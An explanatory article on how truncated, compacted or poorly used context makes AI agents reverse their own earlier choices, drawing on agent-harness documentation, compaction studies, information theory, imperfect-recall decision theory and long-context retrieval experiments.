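# How lossy context and memory make AI agents reverse their own choices

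## How an agent chooses, and what counts as reversing a choice

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It picks an action, receives the result as text, and picks again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Over tasks that long, agents sometimes reverse their own decisions for no visible reason. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to build an inventory service. The agent needs a database library, so it tests two, A and B. Library B is faster but corrupts data under load, so the agent picks A and starts writing code around it. Forty steps later, it starts migrating the project to B. The programmer hasn't asked for this, B has had no new release, and nobody has rerun the tests.

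A person who did this might have forgotten why they ruled B out. An agent can forget more literally, because almost all of its memory of a task is the text sent with each call to the model. If that text no longer includes the load test, all that distinguishes B is that it is the faster library.

### One step of the loop

A language model only turns text into more text. A surrounding program, the harness, controls what text the model receives and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each step starts with a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the working directory, the user's request and the conversation so far. Software converts this text into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new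 tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* shows the whole cycle in six lines of code.

In the database case, the load test is one such tool call. The harness runs the test script and appends a log full of corrupted records. On the next call, the model returns a line with its decision to use A.

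The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout all of this. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users of the company's Claude models, distinguishes knowledge in the weights ("parametric memory") from whatever is in the current text. The result of a load test run this morning can only be in the text. Bolin writes that Codex keeps its requests fully stateless. The harness resends the conversation with every call, so the server need not store it between calls. With caching, the server can reuse its computation for the opening tokens of a prompt if an earlier prompt began with exactly the same ones. This makes the call cheaper but doesn't change the content the model works from.

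The agent's changes to the world carry over too. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. After forty steps the repository is full of calls to library A, and the agent can reopen those files. They show that it picked A, but they contain nothing about B's corrupted records unless the agent wrote the reason in a comment or kept the test log.

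### The full history and the visible context

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, use a notation that keeps the past apart from the text about the past. Write u for the user's instruction, a_i for the agent's i-th action and o_i for the observation that came back. The full history before step t is then

h_t = (u, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

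The visible context z_t is whatever text the harness actually supplies at that step. With M for the model and its fixed settings, the choice is

a_t ~ M(· | z_t),

which means that the action at step t is a random draw from the probabilities that M assigns to the possible actions, given z_t. The history h_t appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only as far as it has got into z_t.

Early in a task, z_t and h_t are the same. They later differ because of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens for its current models and 200,000 for older ones. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but agents fill the space with file contents and command output, which accumulate much faster than conversation. z_t can then fall short of h_t in four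 ways.

A model can fail to use text that is in its context. Accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which practitioners call context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the hard limit from a smaller "effective context window", past which the model's reasoning becomes unacceptably poor. Here z_t equals h_t. The load-test log is still in the prompt, but forty steps of build output follow it, and it has too little influence on what the model does.

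Harnesses also truncate the context, which means they delete text, usually the oldest first. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a function that drops old messages, and the coding agent OpenCode can delete the output of old tool calls. Anthropic offers a similar feature. On its older models, Anthropic's servers also remove earlier "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The agent may therefore lose both the log and its reasoning about the log but keep the line recording that it chose A, or it may lose all three.

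Most popular agents replace old text with a summary, which is called compaction. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes the process for the coding agent Pi. When the conversation nears the limit, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens (about 5 to 20 turns) unchanged and sends everything older to a language model with a request for a structured summary of the goal, the progress and the key decisions. The next prompt consists of the standing instructions, the summary, the recent turns and the new message. Codex now receives an encrypted item as part of the replacement, so a person reading the session cannot fully check what was kept.

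The complete transcript usually still exists on disk, but the agent doesn't work from it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, condensing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens afresh for every query would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes each time with Claude Fable 5. Agents therefore continue from the summary, later compactions summarise earlier ones, and decisions can come to conflict with the original conversation. A summary might contain "database: library A" but omit the reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this as one way compaction fails, because the decision survives while the tool observations behind it become obscure. A summary can also add material. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), most of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems ask for next steps as well as decisions, and the agent afterwards cannot tell a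 plan the summariser wrote from a fact the environment established. In the library example, an added note to "consider B for speed" would look like any other entry.

An agent can also keep notes outside the window, in files or a database, and read them back later. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, reads files named CLAUDE.md throughout a codebase. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of such external memory, traces the development of this memory to the statelessness of the underlying agents. An agent with notes may still fail to retrieve the reason for a choice. It may never have written the reason down, nothing may have prompted it to look, or a search for "database performance" may have returned B's speed figures but not the load test.

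### Reversals, revisions and other inconsistencies

Switching from A to B is a warranted revision if, for example, the programmer writes that company policy requires B, B's maintainers fix the corruption bug, or A turns out to crash on the production server. An unwarranted reversal is a change of choice between the same options with no new evidence, instruction or change in the world to justify it. The philosopher Richard Holton draws a similar line for people. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* describes his view that revising an intention is weakness of will only when the person should not have revised it.

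An agent's choices have to be judged against h_t. Given only z_t, the switch to B may be quite sensible, since the load test is gone and the agent sees two libraries, one faster than the other. The model's reasoning at that step may be sound, and the fault appears only when the switch is compared with what the agent had already found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which a series of choices can serve one's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them. A project stuck halfway between two libraries is an example. The definition of a reversal concerns consistency, not quality. If the load-test script had a bug and B was the better library all along, an agent that switches to B without finding the bug has still reversed itself.

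Two runs of the same agent on the same task may settle on different options without either run reversing a choice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation for 15 models, with five runs per task, on general-assistant tasks and simulated customer service. If a model solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0.04 when three out of five succeed. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for all the models, even though the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, was set to zero wherever a model allowed it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) instead measures how long an agent waits for a larger reward within a single run, when at each of 20 steps it can take a smaller immediate reward and end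 the episode. Giving up is closer to reversal, but lost context need not be the cause, since an agent can give up at step 12 with every earlier step still in its context.

Intransitive choice involves at least three options. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. An agent choosing between libraries might pick A over B because B corrupts data, B over C because C is slow, and C over A because A has an awkward licence. Even if it made the same choice for each pair every time, and so never reversed itself, no ranking of the three libraries would fit its choices.

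Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such cycles in seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). They asked the models to compare every pair of items in sets of 50, in both orders and with four wordings. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking would also produce some cycles, but for nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such errors could explain. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent on its own. The comparisons were separate and not part of a long task, so a cycle in an agent's choices doesn't by itself show that the agent has lost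 anything from memory.

### Restoring the history

When an agent switches strategy right after a compaction, the compaction may not be the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a task can fail after compaction even when compaction played no causal role. mabl's *Why I'm gating compaction on the last tool call* (2026) describes a session in which a click failed, a compaction ran, and the agent then switched to a completely different strategy. The developer blames the summary for removing the record of the failure just when the agent needed it to choose how to recover. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one session with nothing to compare it to.

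We can test whether the missing text caused the switch to B by putting it back. At the step where the agent switched, we replace z_t with h_t, keep the files, tools and instructions fixed, and see whether the model returns to A. One try isn't enough because a_t is a random draw, so we have to sample many times under each context and compare M(B | z_t) with M(B | h_t).

Suppose the model chooses B in 14 of 20 samples when it has the summary, and in 2 of 20 when it has the full history. Then the lost text accounts for most of the switch. This is a systematic shift, a change in the average choice that recurs whenever the same information is lost. If the model chooses B once in 20 samples with either context, the original switch was probably sampling noise, which is variation between runs on the same text. If it chooses B 14 times with both, the agent would have switched to B even with its full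 history in the prompt, so restoring the lost text would not have helped.

Min and colleagues ran tests of this design on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through API calls (structured requests to a program). At matched decision points they gave the model the summary, a truncated history under the same token budget, or the full history, and sampled 10 next actions under each. In a further experiment they took 24 samples per context and computed how far the choices moved from those under the full history, using the total variation distance

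½ Σ_a |M(a | z_t) − M(a | h_t)|,

with a correction for the gap that sampling noise alone would produce. With only two options this is just the difference in the share of B, or 0.6 in the example above. The summaries did shift the model's choices. But the actions were single API calls, a long way from a lasting commitment to one library over another, so the study is a better guide to how to run the test than to how often agents reverse decisions of that kind.

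The test also has limits. If the log was in z_t all along and the model made poor use of it, restoring h_t changes nothing, because the two texts are identical. Testing for this requires shortening the prompt, or repeating the load-test result near its end, and checking whether the agent returns to A. After several compactions, the full history may no longer fit in the window, so only parts of it can be restored. A return to A also doesn't show which part of h_t caused it, since h_t contains both the evidence against B and the agent's own earlier statement that it had chosen A. Restoring each without the other would separate their effects.

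## How lost information becomes a reversed choice

### Summaries made from summaries

An agent's visible context changes a little at every step and a lot at every compaction. Let b be the budget, the amount of text at which the harness starts to shorten the context. After action a_t and observation o_t, the harness appends both:

x_t = z_t + (a_t, o_t).

If x_t fits within b, it becomes the next context, z_{t+1}. Otherwise

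z_{t+1} = C(x_t; b),

where C is whichever method of truncation or compaction the harness uses.

C works on the current context, so each summary after the first is made partly from the previous one. In the library project, a first compaction might turn the load-test log into "B corrupts records under load". A second might shorten this to "B has reliability issues", and a third might drop the line to make room for a list of failing tests. Each edit would be defensible given its input, but the second and third would be made without the log.

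Under the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing a text cannot add information about something outside it. Repeated compaction can therefore only preserve or reduce the context's information about the load test. The agent can regain lost information only from another source, for example by rerunning the test or opening a saved log. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of memory compaction, calls a memory reversible if the agent can re-derive dropped content when a later question requires it. An archive of old messages is reversible in this sense, but a summary that overwrites the previous one is not.

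### The decision, its reasons and the work already done

An agent that has chosen library A has a decision, the reasons for it, and finished work that depends on it. A summary can lose any of these and keep the others, and the result depends on which it loses.

Suppose the summary keeps the test results but loses the line recording the choice of A. The agent has to decide again from the same evidence. If that evidence shows that B is somewhat faster but corrupts records, the agent will almost always choose A again, having only repeated some reasoning. Many engineering decisions are much closer than this. Given two ways of naming database tables, the model might pick one 55% of the time and the other 45%. The rest of the project will then reliably follow the first pick only if the agent still has a record of it.

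An agent can also keep a choice but lose the reason for it, so that its memory contains only "database: library A". Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, model a person or firm that remembers past actions but not the rationale for them. In a stable environment, forgetting the rationale makes them more likely to continue an old policy than full recall would. In a volatile environment, it can make them more likely to follow new signals, which Hirshleifer and Welch call excess impulsiveness. The intuition is that a past choice is evidence that a good reason once existed, and this evidence becomes outdated faster when the world changes quickly.

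Both effects would matter for the library. On a quiet project, the agent may wrongly stay with A after B's maintainers fix the corruption bug, because nothing in its context connects the fix to the decision. On a project whose requirements change every week, a single benchmark showing B's speed might make it switch. Unlike Hirshleifer and Welch's player, though, a language model may not respond optimally to its own forgetting.

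An agent can also reverse a choice because it loses track of finished work. Past work matters to the choice because it affects how much work is left, even though money or effort already spent is a sunk cost and shouldn't count in an option's favour by itself. Leaving aside the corruption bug, suppose finishing with A takes 10 more steps, starting over with B takes 50, and B's speed is worth 25 steps of effort to the programmer. Switching adds 40 steps for a gain worth 25, so the agent should stay with A. If the summary omits the progress so far, the agent expects either option to take 50 steps, and B comes out ahead by 25. The agent would then switch without committing any fallacy about sunk costs. Looking at the repository would correct the estimate, so coding agents should be less exposed to this error than agents whose work leaves nothing to inspect.

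How much a loss of information matters depends on the decisions the agent still has to make. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, define the value of a stored text as the expected loss of the best policy without it minus the expected loss of the best policy with it. In their worked example, an agent has to continue three linked projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena. Quince is either finished or not, and Rue either has a valid audit receipt or doesn't, each with probability one half. Verbena can go out only if Quince is finished and Rue has a valid receipt. A mistake about either Quince or Rue adds 1/4 to the loss, and a mistake about Verbena adds 1/2.

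With no history, the agent does best by assuming that nothing is ready. It is wrong about Quince half the time, about Rue half the time and about Verbena a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. The full history would remove this loss, so it is worth 3/8. A summary that records Quince's status but omits the receipt reduces the expected loss to 1/4, so it is worth only 1/8.

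Lin and colleagues consider an agent that falls back on "nothing is ready" whenever either fact is missing. If Quince is finished, this agent redoes the work despite having the record of its completion, so it gets no value from the summary. In their example, a warranted revision can also lead to an unwarranted one. If the agent has both facts and a notice then invalidates Rue's receipt, marking the receipt as invalid corrects the whole plan. Resetting both projects also corrects Rue and Verbena, but it discards the record that Quince is finished, for an expected loss of 1/8.

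A summary that omits the answer can still help by pointing to it. Lin and colleagues show that a pointer with no information about the answer can make exact recovery easier. For example, the line "load-test results: logs/run3.txt" doesn't show which library failed, but an agent about to reopen the question can read the file first.

### How many bits it takes to repeat a choice

Colaco and Lahjouji derive a lower limit on the error rate of an agent that works from a compacted memory. Their formula covers any answer that depends on the history. Here that answer is an earlier decision, Y. Q is the later situation that calls for it ("which database library does this project use?"), and Ŷ is the option the agent picks. The error rate P_e is the probability that Ŷ differs from Y. The entropy H(Y|Q) is the average number of bits needed to identify the decision once Q is known. For 16 equally likely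 options it is log 16 = 4 bits, with logarithms to base 2. Let b now be the number of bits the summary retains.

The agent's pick depends only on the summary and the question, so it can carry at most b bits of information about Y. The uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing the pick is therefore at least H(Y|Q) − b. Fano's inequality limits this remaining uncertainty from above:

H(Y|Ŷ,Q) ≤ H₂(P_e) + P_e log(|Y| − 1).

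Here |Y| is the number of options, and H₂(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The first term is the cost of stating whether the pick is wrong. If it is wrong, the second covers the cost of stating which of the other options is right. Since H₂ is never more than 1, we can replace it with 1, round |Y| − 1 up to |Y| and rearrange:

P_e ≥ (H(Y|Q) − b − 1) / log|Y|.

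With 16 equally likely options and one retained bit, this gives (4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the agent fails to repeat its decision at least half the time. The true error rate can be much higher. If the retained bit is a single yes-or-no mark, such as whether the chosen library is open source, there are only two possible summaries. The agent can then give at most two different answers, so it is right for at most 2 of the 16 options, an error rate of at least 0.875.

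For two options, the formula is useless. H(Y|Q) is at most 1, so the right-hand side is −b or less, and every error rate satisfies it. The trouble comes from replacing H₂ with 1. When |Y| = 2 the second term of Fano's inequality vanishes, because log 1 = 0, and for two equally likely options what remains is

H₂(P_e) ≥ 1 − b.

With half a bit, P_e must be at least about 0.11. A record that names the right library 89% of the time and the wrong one 11% of the time carries about half a bit, and an agent that follows it reaches this limit. A record that survives intact half the time and is otherwise lost also carries half a bit, but the agent has to guess when the record is lost, so it errs 25% of the time overall.

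If no information about an earlier choice survives, an agent can only guess when it has to choose again. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) illustrates this with a small game. Chance selects one of n actions with equal probability, and a player called Dory has to copy it twice to earn 1. She knows the action on her first move but has forgotten it by her second. With perfect recall she would always earn 1, but without it her best expected payoff is 1/n. An agent is in the same position if it learns from a test which of 16 libraries works and later has to choose again with no trace of the test.

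Real compaction budgets run to thousands of tokens, so there is always room for the name of one library. The limit is therefore useful only when b counts the bits kept about this particular decision, which depends on what the summariser includes. The summariser usually writes before anyone knows which decisions will come up again. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that this ignorance adds H(Q) bits, the entropy of the question, but it can add far more. If only one of eight independent decisions with 16 options each will matter later, a summariser that knows which one needs just 4 bits. Their estimate would add log 8 = 3 bits for not knowing, but a summary that is ready for any of the eight needs 32 bits in total.

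The derivation also assumes that the agent has only the summary and the question. A coding agent that opens the repository can see its decision in the code, so it has almost no uncertainty about what it decided, whatever the summary contains, but it is still uncertain about why.

### How fast a record disappears

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that when an agent repeatedly compacts its memory into irreversible summaries, errors grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, while a memory with an archive stays accurate. They ran a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model read a long document containing twelve scattered key-value facts in chunks, and periodically compacted its working memory. One version overwrote that memory with a new summary each time. The other kept every chunk in an archive and retrieved the relevant one for each question. With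 the archive, the model recalled about 95% of the facts however often it compacted. With summaries, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it compacted most often.

This is a large gap, but the test is small, and Colaco and Lahjouji treat the numbers as illustrations. The model is far weaker than those that run coding agents, and a key-value pair is simpler than a decision with reasons. The archive also stored the whole document, so the two versions didn't really use equal amounts of memory. Colaco and Lahjouji didn't fit a curve to the errors, so the experiment doesn't confirm faster-than-linear growth.

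Simple forgetting would give the opposite shape. If a record has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, the chance that it is gone is 10% after one compaction, 19% after two, 27% after three and 65% after ten (1 − 0.9^10). Each compaction adds less than the one before because the record is less likely to still be there.

Errors could accelerate if later compactions discard a larger share of the old material because more new material competes for the same space. They could also accelerate if the agent recorded the decision in several places. Suppose the decision appears three times and each copy survives independently with probability 0.9 per compaction. The chance that all three are gone starts low and then rises quickly, from 0.1% after one compaction to 0.7% after two, 2% after three and 28% after ten.

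### Many switches or a single one

Whether a lost record produces a flip-flopping agent or a stubborn one depends on what replaces it. Take the case in which nothing about the choice survives, so that the agent chooses afresh at each of n compactions. It picks A with probability p every time, and made its original choice the same way. Two successive choices differ if the agent goes from A to B, with probability p(1−p), or from B to A, with the same probability. The expected number of switches is

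2p(1−p)n,

which is 5 for p = 0.5 and n = 10. If the model leans strongly towards A, with p = 0.9, it is only 1.8.

Now suppose the first compaction produces a wrong record, "database: library B", and later compactions copy it. The agent switches once and stays with B. Judged by the number of switches, this agent would seem much more consistent than the first one, but it uses the wrong library in all ten stretches of work, while the first agent does so in about half of them.

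Most agents fall in between, with a record that usually survives. For them, it matters whether the agent writes down its new choice after losing the record of the old one, as these figures for ten compactions and p = 0.5 show.

| What happens at each compaction | Expected switches |
|---|---|
| No record ever survives | 5 |
| The record survives with probability 0.9; after losing it, the agent never writes another | about 2.1 |
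| The record survives with probability 0.9; after losing it, the agent records its new choice | 0.5 |
| The first compaction produces a wrong record, which persists | 1 |

The persistent wrong record may be a chance error rather than a systematic shift. When a language model writes the summary, C is itself a random draw. The summariser may have written "library B" by accident, and another compaction of the same history might have got it right. Within one run, nearly every sample from that context picks B, so the accident looks like a settled preference. Only repeated compactions of the same history can show whether the summariser regularly writes B, for example because speed figures are easier to condense than a log of corrupted records.

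### Paying again for the same trade

Reversals add a lot of work when each switch takes many steps. If each migration takes 40 steps, the agent expected to switch five times would use 200 steps on migrations in a project that needed 50.

A penalty for switching can also prevent the reversal if the agent knows about it. An agent that rates two options nearly equal expects to gain almost nothing by switching, so even a small penalty should keep it from doing so. But when the context has lost the evidence against B, the agent sees a large advantage in B and will switch whenever that advantage exceeds the penalty. Switching penalties should therefore work better against random reversals than against systematic ones.

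The same comparison determines whether somebody else can profit from the agent's forgetting. Suppose a vendor sells both libraries and charges a fee to convert a licence from one to the other. The agent's context contains B's speed but not the load test, so the agent pays to convert from A to B. It later finds corrupted records and pays to convert back. A compaction then removes the corruption and both conversions from its context, and the vendor can collect both fees again. In a standard money pump, the victim has cyclic preferences. This agent's preferences contain no cycle within any one context, and the cycle arises because its contexts alternate. If the agent stayed in a context that favoured B, it would pay only once.

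An agent can also pay repeatedly for something it has already bought. For example, it might buy a test report, lose both the report and the receipt when its context is compacted, and then buy the report again. If the record of each purchase survives until the next offer with probability q, and the seller keeps offering until the agent refuses, the agent pays 1/q times on average. That is about 1.1 times for q = 0.9 and 10 times for q = 0.1.

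*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a bet that exploits a chooser who forgets having taken it. A coin toss puts the chooser on a road with one stop or a road with two. All the stops look alike, and the chooser can't remember an earlier one. At every stop someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the one-stop road and loses $1 if it isn't. A chooser who considers the two roads equally likely at every stop expects to gain 5 cents from the bet and accepts. But on the two-stop road that chooser accepts twice and loses $2, and so loses an average of 45 cents per trip across the two roads.

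The chooser could have avoided this without remembering anything more. The two-stop road has twice as many stops, so any given stop has a 1/3 chance of being on the one-stop road. At those odds the bet loses 30 cents on average, so a chooser who reasons this way declines it. Forgetting therefore makes an agent exploitable only if the agent also fails to account for its forgetting.

### Plans that a forgetful agent abandons

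Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known case is the absent-minded driver, who wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing. Before he sets off, he plans his route home on the highway. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, the second leads home, worth 4, and past the second exit is a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to plan the same action for both. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be either one. Exiting would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit, although he knew when he made the plan that he would reach an exit.

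A random plan does better but doesn't remove the conflict. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/3. On the road, he considers that this plan always takes him to the first exit and takes him to the second two-thirds of the time. The exit in front of him is therefore the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he now picks a new p to use from here on, his expected payoff is

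0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = 1/3. He would like to leave with probability 2/3, twice as often as planned. The only plan he would never want to change is to leave with probability 5/9, and it is worth about 1.19 against 1.33 for the best plan. For this driver, a plan that survives reconsideration is worse than one that doesn't.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but they deny that this creates a paradox. Whether he has a reason to deviate from his plan depends largely on what he assumes about his behaviour at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein show that if he takes that behaviour as fixed at the planned probability, leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5, so he has none. They find both this assumption and its rival appealing and take no firm view on how to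 resolve the paradox, though they regard committing to the original plan as the right rule of behaviour.

A language-model agent can end up in the same position as the driver. If the visible context is identical at two steps, M(· | z_t) is identical too, and the agent can't plan to act differently the second time. Berker and colleagues give the example of a player, Lenny, who has to choose left for the first half of n moves and right for the second half, with his memory wiped after each move. He would always succeed with perfect recall, but without it he can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gives him a 2^−n probability of success, or about one in a thousand for ten moves. For an agent, a step counter in the prompt would solve the problem.

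A plan can also break down when the agent always knows which step it is at but forgets a fact it learned earlier. The following software project has the same structure as an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, with our own payoffs. The agent learns at the start whether a client's traffic is heavy or light, each with probability one half. It then installs a ready-made server or builds a custom one. A custom server later needs a setting, L for heavy traffic or R for light, but by then a compaction will have removed the traffic figure. With heavy traffic, the ready-made server is worth 2, a custom server with L is worth 3, and a custom server with R is worth 0. With light traffic, a custom server with R is worth 4 and the other options are worth 0.

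The best plan, which earns 3 on average, is to install the ready-made server if traffic is heavy, build a custom one if it is light, and always choose R. But once the agent knows that traffic is heavy, it would rather build a custom server and choose L, which earns 3 instead of 2. This works only if the agent chooses L at the later step, when it has forgotten the traffic figure. If it follows the original plan and chooses R, the custom server earns 0, so losing the figure turns a sensible change of plan into a mistake.

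Berker and colleagues prove that for a player with no opponents who plays as well as possible, forgetting lowers the expected payoff only if chance events occur or the player is absent-minded in the driver's sense. Otherwise, a plan made in advance does as well as memory. A coding agent's standing instructions can serve as that plan. If every prompt begins with "use library A", the agent doesn't need to remember choosing A. But nobody can put the result of a load test in the instructions before running the test. When other players are involved, better recall can even make a player worse off. In one of Berker and colleagues' games, an investment bot that can't tell a free trial from real business behaves honestly in both, so its customer trusts it. With perfect recall, the bot would cheat after the trial, and the customer would expect this and walk away.

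Forgetting can also be a reasonable choice. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, study players whose utility falls as they use more computation, and who may therefore choose to forget. In ordinary games, committing to a strategy in advance and reconsidering it during play give the same results under perfect recall, but can give different results without it. Halpern and Pass show that when computation lowers utility, the two approaches again give the same results under natural assumptions. Agents continue from summaries partly because rereading a long history takes more computation, but existing compaction methods may still discard the wrong information.

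### Choosing with too few memory states

Besides losing particular facts, a chooser can have too little memory to apply a consistent ranking. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models the chooser as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a limited number of states. It reads a list of options one at a time. Depending on its state and the current option, it either stops and makes a choice or moves to some state and reads on. Its state is its only record of earlier options, so the number of states measures how much memory a choice rule needs.

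The simplest rule is satisficing, which takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. This rule needs only one state. Choosing the best option from every list takes n − 1 states if there are n possible options, because the machine has to store the best option so far to compare it with later ones. The top-ranked option needs no state, since the machine can stop as soon as it finds that option.

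Salant proves that any rule with fewer than n − 1 states depends on the order of the list. Suppose the machine picks the same option from the list (x, y) as from (y, x), for every pair. Then at most one option can make it stop immediately, because if both x and y did, it would choose x from (x, y) and y from (y, x). Any two of the remaining options must lead to different states, because otherwise the machine couldn't output the right one later. The machine therefore needs at least n − 1 states. A machine with fewer must have some pair from which it always takes whichever option comes first, or always takes whichever comes second.

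For 16 libraries, the threshold is 15 states, or about 3.9 bits. An agent that reads their descriptions one at a time and carries only one bit between them has two states, so for some pair of libraries its choice depends on which one it read first. As long as the list keeps its order, the agent chooses the same library every time and nobody would notice a problem. If a summary or search result lists the two in the opposite order, the agent reverses its choice without any new information about either.

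An option's position in a list strongly affects whether people choose it. Salant cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981 in which travel agents booked the first flight on the screen 53% of the time and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. He also shows that such behaviour can be optimal. When a chooser has few memory states, the best available rule is a form of satisficing whose standards shift with the options seen so far, and it tends to favour options near the start and at the very end of the list. Others have argued that an inconsistent rule can also be the best one available when the constraint is noise rather than scarce memory.

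Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested the automaton idea in the laboratory. When a computer tracked and organised past events for the participants, they gave up their simpler rules and used optimal rules of maximal complexity. This suggests that the burden of keeping track had kept them from using the optimal rules. A harness could similarly relieve an agent by keeping a running record of the best option so far and the reason it leads. Unlike Salant's machine, which can't go back to an earlier option, an agent with the complete list in its context can, at least in principle, reread all of it before choosing.

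## Decisions that are still in the window but poorly used

An agent might write code for library B even when its whole history is in the prompt, including the line "B corrupts records under load" 150,000 tokens earlier. The cause must then be how the model uses a long text.

Language models use their context through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the information at those tokens using the weights. If one relevant token has score s and n other tokens have score 0, the relevant token's weight is

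e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 10, the token's share is 52% among 20,000 other tokens, 10% among 200,000 and 2% among a million. If a rival token had the same score, each of the two would get 34% among 20,000 others. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and across many layers, and training can sharpen the scores, so these figures don't describe any particular model. But they illustrate how a sentence can lose influence while staying in the prompt, and why one near-duplicate can do more harm than thousands of unrelated tokens.

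### The dip in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions from real Google searches. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A retrieval system picked the other passages for their relevance to the question, which made them plausible distractors. Liu and colleagues then changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

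With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training. Putting the right passage in the middle of the prompt was therefore slightly worse than providing no passages. A version with a context window four times as large scored almost the same at each position. Other models varied less, and Claude-1.3 scored between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was.

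One proposed cause is causal attention. In most language models, each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so if the question comes last, the model processes every passage without access to the question. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simpler task, looking up one of 300 random identifiers, on which the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at the worst position. When they put the query before the data as well as after it, the score rose to 100%. The same change made little difference to the Wikipedia questions, so causal attention can't be the whole explanation. An agent also can't easily put the question first, because when it runs a load test it can't predict which later choice will depend on the result.

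Position encoding, the part of a model that represents word order, may also contribute. MPT-30B-Instruct uses an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and with 20 passages it did best when the answer came last. LongChat-13B uses a different encoding and did best when the answer came first. But the models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't isolate the encoding's effect.

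*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the dip to training data that doesn't teach a model that any position in the context may hold important information. Its proposed remedy was to retrain Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions about segments of roughly 128 tokens placed in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model largely overcame the dip. Its architecture hadn't changed, so causal attention and position encoding don't make the dip unavoidable. This doesn't prove that the original training data caused the dip, because retraining might have compensated for a weakness in the architecture.

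*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the target at six depths, and found a different curve on longer inputs. The models generally favoured the most recent text, and on long inputs they often did better with a target in the middle than with one at the start. The shape of the curve matters for an agent because a decision's relative position shifts towards the start of the context as the task goes on. A decision made 20,000 tokens into a task is at first at the end of the context, then halfway through it at 40,000 tokens and a tenth of the way in at 200,000. With the U-shaped curve, the agent would use the decision worst at around 40,000 tokens and somewhat better after that, whereas with the pattern in *HELMET* it would use the decision less and less.

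### Length, near-duplicates and missing keywords

By mid-2025, position had stopped mattering for simple retrieval. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, covers 18 models. Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths and found that position had no notable effect. Position still mattered when the models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They placed the different word most accurately when it came early.

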